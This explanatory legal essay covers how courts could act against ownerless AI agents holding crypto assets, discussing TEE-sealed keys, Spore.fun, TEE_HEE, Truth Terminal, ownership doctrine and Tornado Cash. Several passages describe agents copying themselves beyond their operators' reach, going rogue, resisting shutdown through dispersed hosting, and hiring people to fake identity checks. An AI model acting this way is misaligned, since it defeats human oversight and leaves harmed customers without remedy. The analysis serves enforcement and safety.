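# Enforcing the law against AI agents that hold crypto assets and have no owner

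## Wallets, keys and what a court needs in order to act

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing a trade or making a payment, without a person approving each step. A crypto asset is a unit of value that exists as an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in matching copies. Software can hold and spend crypto assets without a bank account, and it can use them to rent the computers it runs on. An agent may therefore keep running after the person who launched it has disappeared, or when nobody can show who that person was. An ownerless agent is one that holds assets and acts when no one can identify a person who owns or controls it.

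The legal difficulty begins when the agent causes a loss. Courts and regulators work mainly through people. They can order a person to stop, hand over property or pay compensation, and can fine or jail a person who refuses. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that an agent's wallet may be able to move money and enter transactions with no human involved, but that existing US law cannot hold the agent responsible when something goes wrong.

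It is uncertain how often AI agents will hold crypto assets without an owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a danger of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but leaves the question of which such dangers are realistic to further research. The law has dealt with comparable problems. Some US states let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs shared software and funds by token votes, register as a company. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar trades in the United States, sued Ooki DAO, which had not registered as a company. Courts have also long arrested ships, so that a claim can proceed against the vessel itself when its owner is out of reach. Whether any of these approaches would work against an ownerless agent depends first on how crypto assets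 move.

### Who can move a crypto asset

A blockchain address works much like an account number. On Ethereum, the blockchain whose coin is ether, wallet software creates one in three steps:

- It generates a private key, which is a random number of 64 hexadecimal characters.
- It computes a public key from the private key.
- It runs the public key through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address.

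The calculation cannot be reversed, so a person who sees the address cannot work out the private key. Creating an ordinary account costs nothing, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation. Users also don't have to register or prove their identity, a feature of cryptocurrency that Allen and colleagues single out as relevant to AI.

To send ether, the holder of the private key writes a transaction that names the recipient and the amount, and digitally signs it with the key. The computers that maintain the ledger check that the signature matches the sending address and that the address has enough ether. They also check a counter, which prevents anyone from running an old signed transaction again. If these checks pass, the transaction goes into the ledger. No one checks who the signer is, whether the signer has a right to the money, or whether the signer is human.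 *Ethereum accounts* describes an ordinary account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys".

A wallet stores keys, while the coins remain entries on the ledger. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), states that nobody can change or replace a private key after it is created, and that a person who loses the key permanently loses access to the assets. Because someone else may hold a copy of the key, an official who finds it has to use it at once to send the assets to a new address.

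The same bulletin overstates the law when it tells investors that their keys prove their ownership. A signature proves only control, because a thief with a copied key can produce one as valid as the victim's. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) more accurately describes the private key as a "bearer asset". An ordinary web service can limit or withdraw the access codes it issues, whereas a private key gives full control to whoever has it. The paper, which surveys more than 300 works on agents and blockchains, treats signing by the agent itself as one of the established ways of connecting the two.

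A completed transfer is also very hard to undo. A bank can reverse a payment on its own or under a court order, but a public blockchain has no central operator that could do so. The best-known exception dates from 2016, when an attacker drained about $50 million worth of ether from an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Ether holders voted for a new version of the ledger that returned the money, and most users moved to it. Others kept running the old ledger, where the theft was never reversed. The reversal required the agreement of most of a worldwide network, which a claimant with an ordinary loss cannot expect to get.

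### Smart contracts, stablecoins and custodians

Some addresses have no private key because they belong to smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold assets. A smart contract's code alone determines when its assets move. The contract acts only when a transaction reaches it, and every computer that runs it must get the same result. An AI agent, by contrast, runs on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, and somebody owns those computers. Its output can vary from one run to the next, and it can start transactions itself and may use smart contracts.

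A stablecoin is a token that keeps a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a payment stablecoin as a digital asset for payment or settlement whose issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), the act requires issuers to back every dollar of stablecoins with at least a dollar of reserves, such as cash, bank deposits and short-dated Treasury bills. A stablecoin therefore has a company behind it, and the issuer of a major dollar stablecoin can freeze the tokens at a given address. A token that its issuer can freeze is an issuer-controlled token. Ether and bitcoin are native assets, which means they have no issuer that could freeze them.

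Many people leave their crypto assets with a trading service or another custodian, which controls the private keys and takes instructions from the customer much as a bank would. This is the most familiar arrangement for a court, since the custodian is a business that can receive an order and carry it out.

### Five things that enforcement needs

To stop a wrongdoer and compensate the victims, a court needs a defendant or a thing to proceed against, jurisdiction, notice, custody of the assets, and a remedy that someone can carry out. In most lawsuits, the defendant's presence provides nearly all of these. When an AI agent has no owner, the claimant has to find each one separately.

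**In personam and in rem.** A proceeding in personam is against a person, and the judgment binds that person and can impose a personal obligation to pay. A proceeding in rem is against a thing (the res), and the judgment binds everyone's interest in that thing but does not reach other property. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Shaffer v. Heitner* in 1977 (FindLaw, 2024). Suppose customers have lost $3 million and a court has power over $1.5 million in ether. In rem, they can recover at most $1.5 million. A judgment in personam against a known wrongdoer would let them pursue that person's house and bank account for the rest.

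The agent itself is a poor candidate for defendant. The *GENIUS Act*, for example, defines "person" to cover individuals, companies, trusts, associations and other business entities, but does not mention software. Proceeding against the assets instead solves only part of the problem. The Court in *Shaffer* adopted the view that "jurisdiction over a thing" is shorthand for jurisdiction over people's interests in it. The unknown person who launched the agent may have such an interest, as may its customers and creditors, and they keep their rights even if the court papers name a quantity of ether as the defendant.

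**Jurisdiction** is the court's authority over the person or thing. In *Shaffer*, the owner of one share in the Greyhound bus company sued 28 present and former officers and directors in Delaware. They lived elsewhere, so the Delaware court tried to bring them in by seizing stock that belonged to 21 of them. The Supreme Court refused to allow this because the stock had nothing to do with the alleged mismanagement, and its legal presence in Delaware was not enough. A state court needs "minimum contacts", meaning ties among the defendant, the state and the dispute that make it fair to hold the case there.

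Two points in *Shaffer* are more helpful to victims of an ownerless agent. The state where property is located will normally have jurisdiction over a dispute about rights in that property. The Court also left open whether property alone might be enough for jurisdiction when the claimant has no other forum, and a claimant with no identifiable defendant could plausibly be in that position. Either argument requires the claimant to say where the property is, which is not obvious for ether because it is an entry on a ledger with copies in many countries.

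**Notice.** The US standard comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York trust company had pooled the money of 113 small trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to complain of mismanagement during the period. The company announced the case only in a local newspaper, once a week for four weeks, without naming the beneficiaries. The Court held that due process requires "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and to give them a chance to object. A "mere gesture" is not enough. The sender must choose a method that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might reasonably adopt.

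The company had the names and addresses of some beneficiaries, and for them a newspaper notice was inadequate when a letter would have cost so little. Publication was sufficient for beneficiaries whom the company could not identify or locate with due diligence. The Court accepted "even a probably futile means of notification" where nothing better is practicable. It declined to make the answer depend on whether the case was in rem or in personam, so a claimant cannot avoid the duty to give notice by suing the assets. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the standard to a Kentucky eviction statute and found the notice to the tenants too weak to support final orders against them.

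*Mullane* leaves room to proceed against an ownerless agent whose launcher is unknown, because a court can bind unknown people after a serious but unsuccessful attempt to reach them. If the agent has a website, a customer chat or an active blockchain address, a newspaper notice alone would be hard to defend as a serious attempt, because a message through those channels costs little and is more likely to reach someone. The U.S. Supreme Court also observed that the seizure of a ship or other tangible property usually comes to its owner's attention, and that an owner who does not respond may have abandoned it, in which case the proceeding takes nothing from them. Ether is not tangible, but its movements are public, and a launcher who still watches the address would see the ether leave. The New York court had appointed guardians to represent the absent beneficiaries, and one of them, Kenneth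 Mullane, brought the challenge. A judge could make a similar appointment to hear the other side when nobody appears for the agent.

**Custody of the assets.** The property must still be there when the court gives judgment. A footnote in *Shaffer* explains that courts traditionally seized property at the outset because a defendant could otherwise defeat the case by disposing of it. An AI agent that learns of a lawsuit can empty a crypto address within minutes, so officials may have to take custody of the assets before giving notice. In *Shaffer*, the Delaware court had seized the Greyhound stock without taking any certificates, by having "stop transfer" orders placed on the company's books. A stablecoin issuer or a custodian can block transfers in a similar way. No company keeps the books for ether, so officials need either the private key or the cooperation of whoever can sign transactions.

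A court needs a remedy that someone can carry out. An order to stop trading achieves nothing if it reaches only software that has no reason to comply. Someone must be able to switch off a computer, block a token, sign a transfer, or sell the assets and distribute the money. This can be someone other than the wrongdoer, such as a hosting company, an issuer, a custodian or a court officer, provided that the court has authority over them and they have the technical means.

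### The example agent

In this hypothetical example, an unknown person launched an AI agent. Its private key is sealed, meaning that protected hardware created the key and no person is supposed to be able to read it. The agent runs an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and operate, on computers it rents with crypto. It sells leveraged crypto trades to retail customers in the United States without registering with any regulator. Leverage multiplies risk, so a customer who puts down $1,000 to control a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price moves 10 percent the wrong way. The customers lose $3.0 million in total.

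| What the agent holds | Value | Who can move or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer-controlled stablecoin at its own address | $1.2 million | The agent can send it; the issuer can freeze it |
| Balance at a custodial trading service | $0.3 million | The trading service, which controls the keys |
| Ether at its own address | $1.5 million | Only the agent, by signing |

The holdings are worth exactly what the customers lost, so the court can compensate them in full only if it reaches all of the holdings. Half of the money is in the form that is hardest to reach. Even if the court reaches everything, costs or a fall in the price of ether would leave a shortfall.

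Five questions show how far a legal model gets against this agent:

1. Whom or what does the claimant name in the proceeding?
2. How does the court give notice?
3. Which of the three holdings does the judgment reach?
4. Does the agent stop?
5. Do the customers get their money?

The last two questions can have different answers. A freeze on the stablecoin would secure $1.2 million, but the agent could keep selling trades and paying for its computers with ether. Shutting down the computers would protect future customers, but if the only copy of the sealed key were lost in the process, the $1.5 million in ether would stay visible on the ledger and nobody could ever pay it out.

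## How an agent comes to have no controller

A controller is a person who can in fact direct an agent, stop it or move its assets. Different people may have these three powers. A developer may be able to change an agent's instructions while a hosting company can switch off its computer, and perhaps neither can sign a transfer from its wallet. People who say an agent has no controller may mean that nobody has any of these powers, or only that nobody knows who does, in which case an investigator could still find the controller.

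### Six ways to lose a controller

The person who launched the example agent is anonymous but may still have full control of it, with a copy of the key (if they did not really seal it) and a password for the rented computers. An investigator can start with the first payments into the agent's address, which stay on the public ledger. Somebody probably bought that crypto with ordinary money, and Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation applies mainly at the points where people exchange crypto and ordinary money. A trading service may therefore have a record of the buyer's name. The agent's website, hosting account and social media accounts can also lead to a person.

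A controller may also have died. Blockchains don't register deaths, so the key keeps working and the agent keeps trading. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) call an agent "feralized" when it has lost the person who supervised it and its behaviour drifts toward whatever keeps it funded. The term also covers agents whose owners have lost the keys. Whether the controller has died or lost the key, an investigator may well know whose agent it was. An executor can search the dead person's devices and papers for a backup of the key, and an owner who has lost a key can at least explain how the agent works. Whoever finds a backup becomes the new controller.

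Hu and Fangting's paper is a work of design fiction, so its evidence about the future is only as good as its reasoning. It presents an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal. Someone could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over the agents of an owner who is still alive. A rule that transfers valuable agents when their owner dies could also give someone a reason to kill the owner. In the last round of attacks, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and names an invented human as its heir, so the records show a verified owner who does not exist.

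Abandonment can look the same from outside as the developer's death, but a developer who has abandoned an agent may still have the key. If so, the agent still has a controller, and a court that finds the developer can order them to use their control. The dates of the last login, code change and withdrawal are useful evidence of whether the developer has abandoned the agent. A withdrawal to the developer's own account after the supposed abandonment would suggest that they had not.

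Some developers give up the keys on purpose, usually by having protected hardware create them. A developer who wants the public to believe this has to publish the code and explain the set-up, so the investigator is likely to know who the developer is. The investigator still has to check whether the developer kept a recovery option, a right to update the software or access to the computer.

An agent escapes when it copies itself to computers that its operator does not control. The operator is then known and may have the original model, the instructions and detailed logs, but can't stop the copy. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models copied themselves on a single machine. In other tests, models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers but not the whole sequence, partly because of identity checks. Models have improved quickly since then, so these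 failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. An agent can also disobey its operator while the operator can still shut it down. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* makes this distinction in discussing a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which agents went rogue but did not copy their models or try to obtain replacement computers.

The last case is a dispersed crowd of token holders. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how people who held an agent's token in Spore.fun, an experiment with self-reproducing agents, could vote on the purpose and characteristics of its "child" agents. A crowd like this has control as a group even if no member has it alone. When voting takes place on a blockchain, an investigator can see which addresses voted and how many tokens each held. The investigator may find that a few large holders decide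 everything, because votes usually count in proportion to tokens. If too few holders vote, the group can no longer make decisions and the agent carries on without it.

A court may not know at first which of these situations it faces. If the example agent's launcher does not respond, they may be hiding, dead or no longer interested, and each possibility requires a different search.

### How hardware seals a private key

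A developer who has seen a key cannot prove that they gave it up, because they could have kept a copy. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the computer's operator. Most mobile phones contain one, for example to guard the face data that unlocks the phone, and server processors now have them too.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how a team from Nous, an AI developer, and the blockchain group Teleport/Flashbots used a TEE for an agent called TEE_HEE. The agent posted on the social network X and had an Ethereum wallet. The method works as follows:

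1. The developers publish the agent's source code and package it in a form that the processor can load.
2. The processor runs the package in isolated memory. The operating system and the computer's administrators cannot read or change what is inside.
3. The program generates a private key in that memory and computes the public key from it. The code never sends the private key out.
4. The TEE produces a signed certificate called a quote. It contains a hash of the software, which works as a fingerprint, and a piece of data that the program chooses, such as its public key. It also shows whether the processor's built-in software is up to date. A chain of signatures leads back to the manufacturer, which was Intel in this case.
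5. An outsider builds the published code, computes its hash and compares the result with the quote.

The last two steps make up remote attestation. A matching quote is good evidence that a genuine processor ran this exact code and that the code produced this public key. Somebody also has to read the code to conclude that no person has the private key, because the hashes will match even if the code contains a hidden way to withdraw the money. Allen and colleagues point out that when a developer keeps the code secret, attestation can show only that some program ran correctly.

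Attestation doesn't cover anything outside the TEE. TEE_HEE's AI model ran on OpenRouter, an outside service that the developers had to trust to run their queries faithfully. A person who controls the model can influence what an agent does with its money even if no one can extract the key from the TEE.

Software also needs updates, and computers eventually fail. TEE_HEE ran on a framework called dstack, which addresses both problems. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes how a protected program can move from one TEE machine to another and how the framework manages code changes without a central authority. This is convenient for developers, but it adds more things to trust. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide on a Flashbots forum, lists some ways the protection could fail: someone could update the program without proper approval, compromise the service that manages the keys, or use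 a computer with no TEE to produce a fake attestation.

The people who can approve updates to the agent's code are probably an investigator's best lead. Depending on how the system manages its keys, new code could sign a transfer or release the private key. If a committee can install such code, the agent has a controller, even if its developers say the keys are sealed.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Allen and colleagues explain that a TEE's designers focus on protecting it from other software on the same computer, and do much less to protect it from someone with physical access and the right equipment. Makers of current server processors gave up some physical protection so that a TEE could handle far more memory. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this by intercepting data between the processor and the memory. Users therefore have to trust the company that houses the machine not to attack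 it and to keep other attackers away. Mistakes in chip design have also let attackers in without physical access. One, called ÆPIC Leak, allowed software to extract secrets and forge attestations.

Users must also trust the manufacturer. A manufacturer that worked with a spy agency could issue valid certificates for a fake TEE. This would not necessarily let it read a program already running in a real TEE, so a court should not assume that Intel could hand over the example agent's key on request, but it should not assume that the key is impossible to extract either.

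### Unstoppable, self-sovereign and sovereign agents

Researchers use several names for agents that people cannot easily control, and the definitions differ in ways that matter for enforcement. Allen and colleagues define unstoppable autonomous agents as autonomous agents "that cannot be shut down". These agents may have wallets and social media accounts, but the definition does not require them. Someone may launch such an agent deliberately, or an agent that provides an ordinary service may escape and copy itself.

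Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, are more interested in how an agent pays for itself. A self-sovereign agent sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human participation. It can work unsupervised, obtain what it needs to keep running, move or copy itself to other computers, and adapt when conditions change. The authors describe four levels on the way there:

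| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with computers and accounts that a human sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2 | Earn and spend enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down the computer or account on which it depends |
| 3 | Set up copies of itself on new computers | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
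| 4 | Change its own strategies, tools and code as well | Hosts must remove copies while the agent adapts to their methods |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over a period at least equals the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. An agent that expects to earn $100 a day and spends $80 meets the condition. If its costs rise to $120 a day, it can continue only until its savings run out.

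Level 3 depends on whether the agent can persist by starting working copies faster than others take them down. If it starts five copies a day and hosts remove three, the number of copies grows. If hosts remove seven, the copies eventually disappear, even though no single removal is enough to stop the agent.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines an agent as sovereign when no single party has the practical power to end it, whether or not it earns revenue. Sovereignty is a matter of degree and depends more on where the agent runs than on how intelligent it is. A very capable agent on an ordinary cloud service is not sovereign, because the cloud company can switch it off, but a simple program with fixed rules can be highly sovereign if it runs on a large blockchain. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) had earlier linked self-sovereignty to an agent's ownership of its wallet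 keys and control of digital assets, which is easier to achieve.

An agent with a sealed key on one rented server would be self-sovereign in this earlier sense, and at Level 2 if it covered its costs, but it would not be unstoppable. If a criminal group paid to run an agent on hundreds of computers, the agent might be sovereign in Hu and Rong's 2026 sense without earning anything. Allen and colleagues' wording is the strictest, because an agent that several companies could stop by acting together is not literally impossible to shut down, though it can still be sovereign.

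Under any of these definitions, somebody may still profit from the agent. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent's copies share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these to appear sooner than fully independent agents because developers want the income. An agent like this could be very hard to stop and still have an owner, whom an investigator might find by following the payments. And an ownerless agent may run on a single computer that one company can turn off. Legal title to an ownerless agent's assets is a separate question.

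### The agents that have existed so far

The fullest account of such agents in operation is of Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralized computing project, launched on December 25, 2024. Each agent was a program built on a large language model, with its keys in a TEE. It started by issuing a meme coin, a token whose price depends mostly on public attention. If the token reached a total valuation of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly different settings. If the token didn't reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was programmed to shut down. The agents were supposed to pay for their computing with their own funds.

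Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, collected 17,214 posts and replies that the original agent made between January and April 2025. They also traced Solana transactions and held two interviews with core developers. They found that the agents issued tokens, posted and reproduced as planned. There were two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running.

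Its token had a market value of $1.1 million on that date, while its wallet held $114,072.45. Market value is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens, many of which belong to other people, so it is a poor guide to what a creditor could collect. Hu and Rong report that self-funding worked as designed, but one day's wallet balance cannot show whether the agent's income covered its computing bills over time.

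People intervened in the experiment several times. Automated traders bought new tokens the moment they appeared, so the developers changed the launch procedure to protect later generations. Users found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times. The agents needed X to reach buyers, and X could limit or suspend their accounts. X also required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools.

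Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether the developers could stop the agents. In 2025 they reported that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. In their 2026 paper, they write that not even the original developers can terminate an agent after launch. The 2025 account is more convincing for the period it covers because it comes from the study that included interviews with the developers.

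Truth Terminal had even more human help. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as a performance art project, and it became known for provocative posts on X. It asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin from him. Supporters then launched a meme coin called GOAT, which reached a valuation of $1 billion in late 2024. But Nous Research notes that people copied the AI's text and posted it by hand, and that Ayrey also had the account password and private key. An investigator could easily have found a controller.

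Freysa was an agent in charge of a prize fund, and participants tried to persuade it to pay out. According to Hu and Rong, nobody could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it. But people had designed the experiment and written its rules, and the agent was independent only in its control of the prize fund. Freysa shows that software can hold the power to move assets while people keep the other powers.

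TEE_HEE briefly came closer to a full separation. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a design in which no developer could act as the agent during the run. After seven days, the program revealed the account credentials to a human administrator. The developers also acknowledged that they could "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran the agent.

There is little evidence that any agent paid its own costs in 2026. *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*, a P2P Foundation wiki page, describes an agent called Navir that supposedly funds itself with its own token and moves to a new computer whenever one fails. This is the project's promotional text, and confirming it would require records of both income and computing costs. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist and that costs could exceed revenue in the near term.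 They cited an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but revenue alone does not show a profit. They also argued that an agent needs to break even in only one narrow line of work, and that running costs are falling.

### Whoever runs the servers can switch them off

The strongest doubt about ownerless agents is that they still run on servers, which the people who operate them can turn off. Allen and colleagues list it as a misconception that a crypto wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Modern agents already have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, and a wallet doesn't add to it or make the agent harder to shut down. It only lets the agent make payments without a person approving each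 one, which software can also do through the ordinary financial system.

The agents described above support this view. Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, and TEE_HEE ran on a single machine. Protected hardware does not prevent a shutdown, since an administrator who cannot look inside a TEE can still stop the whole program. Anyone who argues that an agent is unstoppable has to explain why nobody can shut it down this way.

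Supporters of decentralized computing answer that an agent does not have to depend on one company. In a decentralized physical infrastructure network (DePIN), many independent owners rent out their computers for crypto. Software matches them with customers, who need no one's permission to join. Hu and Rong argue that the owner of a machine in such a network cannot see what runs inside a TEE, so they cannot recognize a harmful agent and refuse to host it. If one machine stops, the same code can start on another. Qu and colleagues likewise believe that control by cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out.

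This answer shows that a persistent agent is possible, but Hu and Rong go too far in suggesting that the companies and individuals involved could not comply with a legal order. If an investigator can identify the machine or the rental account, the host can stop the program without reading it. Finding the right machine is harder, as is finding the next one if the agent has moved.

Hu and Rong point out that, besides computers, an agent in a decentralized network needs token markets for funding and blockchains for coordination, and that these two dependencies could give authorities some leverage. They also accept that several parties might together stop an agent that none of them could stop alone. This claim is more modest than their description of sovereign agents as "non-terminable", and it fits the evidence better.

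The example agent rents its computers with crypto, so its payments may show how many hosts it has. If all the payments go to one company, that company can stop the agent, and a court needs authority over only that company. If the payments go to a network with hundreds of independent owners, removing one machine may have no effect on the agent.

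## Who owns assets that only an AI agent can move

Even if a court could stop the example agent, it would still have to decide who is entitled to the $3.0 million. The answer depends on control, title and capacity to own, which are easy to confuse. Control is the practical ability to move an asset. Title is a legal right to the asset that courts will enforce against other people. Capacity to own is the legal ability to hold title. A thief with a copied private key has control and the capacity to own, but no title. The victim keeps title, as does a person who has lost their only key. A two-year-old can hold title to a house without controlling it.

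Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, model rules for digital assets that many US states have adopted, also separates control from ownership. A person controls a digital asset if they can use it, transfer it and keep others from doing so, but whether they own it depends mostly on other law.

### Whether software can own anything

The usual argument against ownership by an AI agent is that only a legal person can hold title, and software is not a legal person. The agent's assets must therefore belong to someone else or to no one.

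The first premise, that only a legal person can own property, is sound. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman 2020) lists owning property among the things that legal personality typically allows a corporation to do, along with suing, making contracts and taking on debt. Apparent exceptions still involve a person. If someone leaves money for the care of a dog, for example, a trustee holds title to the money.

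The second premise is true today, but a legislature could make it false. Indian temples and a New Zealand river have legal personality, and Chesterman has little doubt that a state could give an AI system some form of it. A company can already own assets that software manages.

Some people will object that sole control of a private key is effectively ownership. On this view, if only the agent can move the ether, the agent decides who gets it and keeps everyone else out, and a court's opinion about title doesn't change that.

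But the example agent has sole control of at most half its money, the ether, and only if its key stays sealed and nobody else can change its code.

Sole control also doesn't give the agent all the rights of an owner. Suppose the agent sends $50,000 in ether to a promoter who knows that the money came from defrauded customers. The customers may be able to recover it from the promoter, because a transfer by someone without good title does not normally end other people's rights. Article 12 protects a buyer who pays for an asset in good faith, gains control of it and doesn't know of a competing claim, but this promoter would not qualify. An enforcer who has investigated control and found a way to seize the ether must therefore also investigate title, which determines who receives the money.

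### The possible owners

The person who launched the agent has the simplest claim. If they funded it with their own crypto, they owned that crypto at the start, and they could not have given it to the agent because a gift needs a recipient who can own things. The agent's earnings probably belong to the launcher too. Chesterman notes that trading algorithms already make binding agreements with each other on behalf of ordinary legal persons. If the launcher has died, ownership passes to their estate.

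If the launcher owns the agent's assets, that mostly helps the customers, since a judgment against the launcher could be paid from those assets. The launcher is also unlikely to come forward and compete for the money, because proving title would require proving that they launched the agent, which would identify them as a defendant.

Customers may have a claim to the assets themselves. When someone obtains property by fraud or mistake, a court can declare that they hold it on constructive trust and must hand it over to the person who lost it. This puts the victim ahead of the wrongdoer's ordinary creditors. Courts normally impose a constructive trust on the person who holds title, and here that person is unknown. But they have long appointed a new trustee when a trust lacks one, and a judge could plausibly do the same for the agent's assets.

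To claim the agent's ether, the customers would have to show more than a loss. A customer who understood the risks and lost a leveraged bet does not own any of it. The agent's failure to register may entitle that customer to damages, but damages are a debt and do not give any ownership of the ether. A customer whom the agent deceived about the trades has a stronger claim to it.

They would also have to trace their money into what the agent now holds. Suppose customers paid $1.5 million in ether into the agent's address and the agent spent all but $600,000. Income from an unrelated service later brought the balance back to $1.5 million. Under the traditional rule for mixed funds, the customers can trace only $600,000, the lowest balance in between, and they are ordinary creditors for the rest. This is easier to work out than with a bank account, because the public ledger shows the address's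 balance after every transaction.

A stranger might claim the ether as abandoned property. At common law, an owner abandons property by voluntarily giving it up with no intention of reclaiming it, and the next person to take possession of it with the intention of keeping it becomes the owner. A launcher who died or lost the key did not abandon the ether. One who deliberately sealed the key and walked away may have, but an owner can give up control of the ether and still keep the right to it. A launcher who receives a share of the agent's profits has clearly not abandoned the business.

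The stranger would also have to get the ether, perhaps by extracting the key from the hardware. Breaking into the host's computer to do this could be a crime. A person who takes abandoned property has paid nothing for it, so the stranger would not be protected as a good-faith buyer, and the customers could still assert a constructive trust. A court has good reason to be sceptical of the stranger's claim, since accepting it would reward whoever hacked the agent first.

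The last possible owner is the government. Escheat is the right of a US state to take property that has no owner, typically because somebody died without heirs. In England, ownerless property goes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, including anything a company still owned when it was dissolved. Neither doctrine applies merely because the owner is hard to find. Even if one did apply, the government would get title to the ether but have no way to move it.

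US states also have unclaimed property statutes, which transfer custody of the property to the state and usually let the owner claim it back later. The Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act, a 2016 model statute, expressly covers virtual currency. It requires a "holder" to report and deliver property, and defines a holder as a person who is obliged to hold the property for its owner or to pay it to them. A custodial trading service fits this definition, so it must turn the property over to the state after a period without contact from the owner, often three or five years.

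Only the $0.3 million at the trading service clearly falls under a statute of this kind. Even there, the period might never begin, because an agent that trades every day would look like an active customer. The stablecoin issuer somewhat resembles a holder because it must redeem its tokens, but it may have no name or address for the person it owes. Nobody holds the $1.5 million in ether on the owner's behalf. The company that houses the agent's computer has the key on its premises, but it has not promised to deliver ether to anyone.

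It isn't even clear which state could claim the ether. In *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the state of the owner's last known address in the debtor's records has the right to unclaimed debts and similar intangible property. If the records show no address, the right goes to the state where the debtor is incorporated. Ether has no debtor, so neither rule identifies a state.

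English law was also unclear on whether crypto assets could be property at all. It traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property: things a person can possess, such as a car, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A crypto token doesn't fit well in either group. English judges had nevertheless treated tokens as property in several cases, and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither group. The act leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify and does not determine who owns them.

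The example agent's unknown launcher most likely has title to its assets, but deceived customers probably have a stronger claim to whatever they can trace.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

A US appeals court considered a related problem in a case about Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where crypto came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret password, which can later be used to withdraw the same amount to a new address. When thousands of people use the pool, it is very hard to tell which deposit funded which withdrawal.

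Judge Don Willett (2024) recounted the software's history in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The developers uploaded it in 2019 and could at first update the pool contracts. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently removed anyone's ability to change at least 20 contracts, including the pools. The developers then announced a DAO, whose members could vote on new projects and some optional features but could not change the pools.

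People used Tornado Cash for lawful and unlawful purposes. One of the plaintiffs wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization that had stolen nearly $1 billion in crypto, used it to launder money. In August 2022 the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, and in November it issued a replacement designation covering 53 Ethereum addresses. US prosecutors separately charged two of the developers, including Roman Storm.

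OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The sanctions were therefore valid only if there was property, there was a foreign person or entity, and that person or entity had an interest in the property. Six users sued, and the trial court ruled for the Treasury on all three points. On November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed because it found no property.

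The act does not define "property", so the court used the word's ordinary meaning, something capable of being owned. An owner has at least some power over a thing, including the right to exclude other people from it. After the ceremony, nobody could change or delete the pool contracts or stop anyone from using them. Even under the sanctions, North Korean users could still make withdrawals.

The Treasury argued that its own regulations defined property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court replied that everything on the agency's list was still something a person could own. It also held that the pools were not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and nobody was on the other side. Unlike a vending machine, to which the trial court had compared them, the pools had no owner who could restock or unplug them. The court considered them tools that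 people could use to provide a service, not services themselves, because services involve human effort.

The Treasury also pointed to the profits that people who held the DAO's tokens could make. Some Tornado Cash users paid intermediaries called relayers, who covered their transaction fees, and part of the relayers' income could go to the token holders. But these payments went through a different contract that people could still change, and the court found that the pools earned nothing for their creators.

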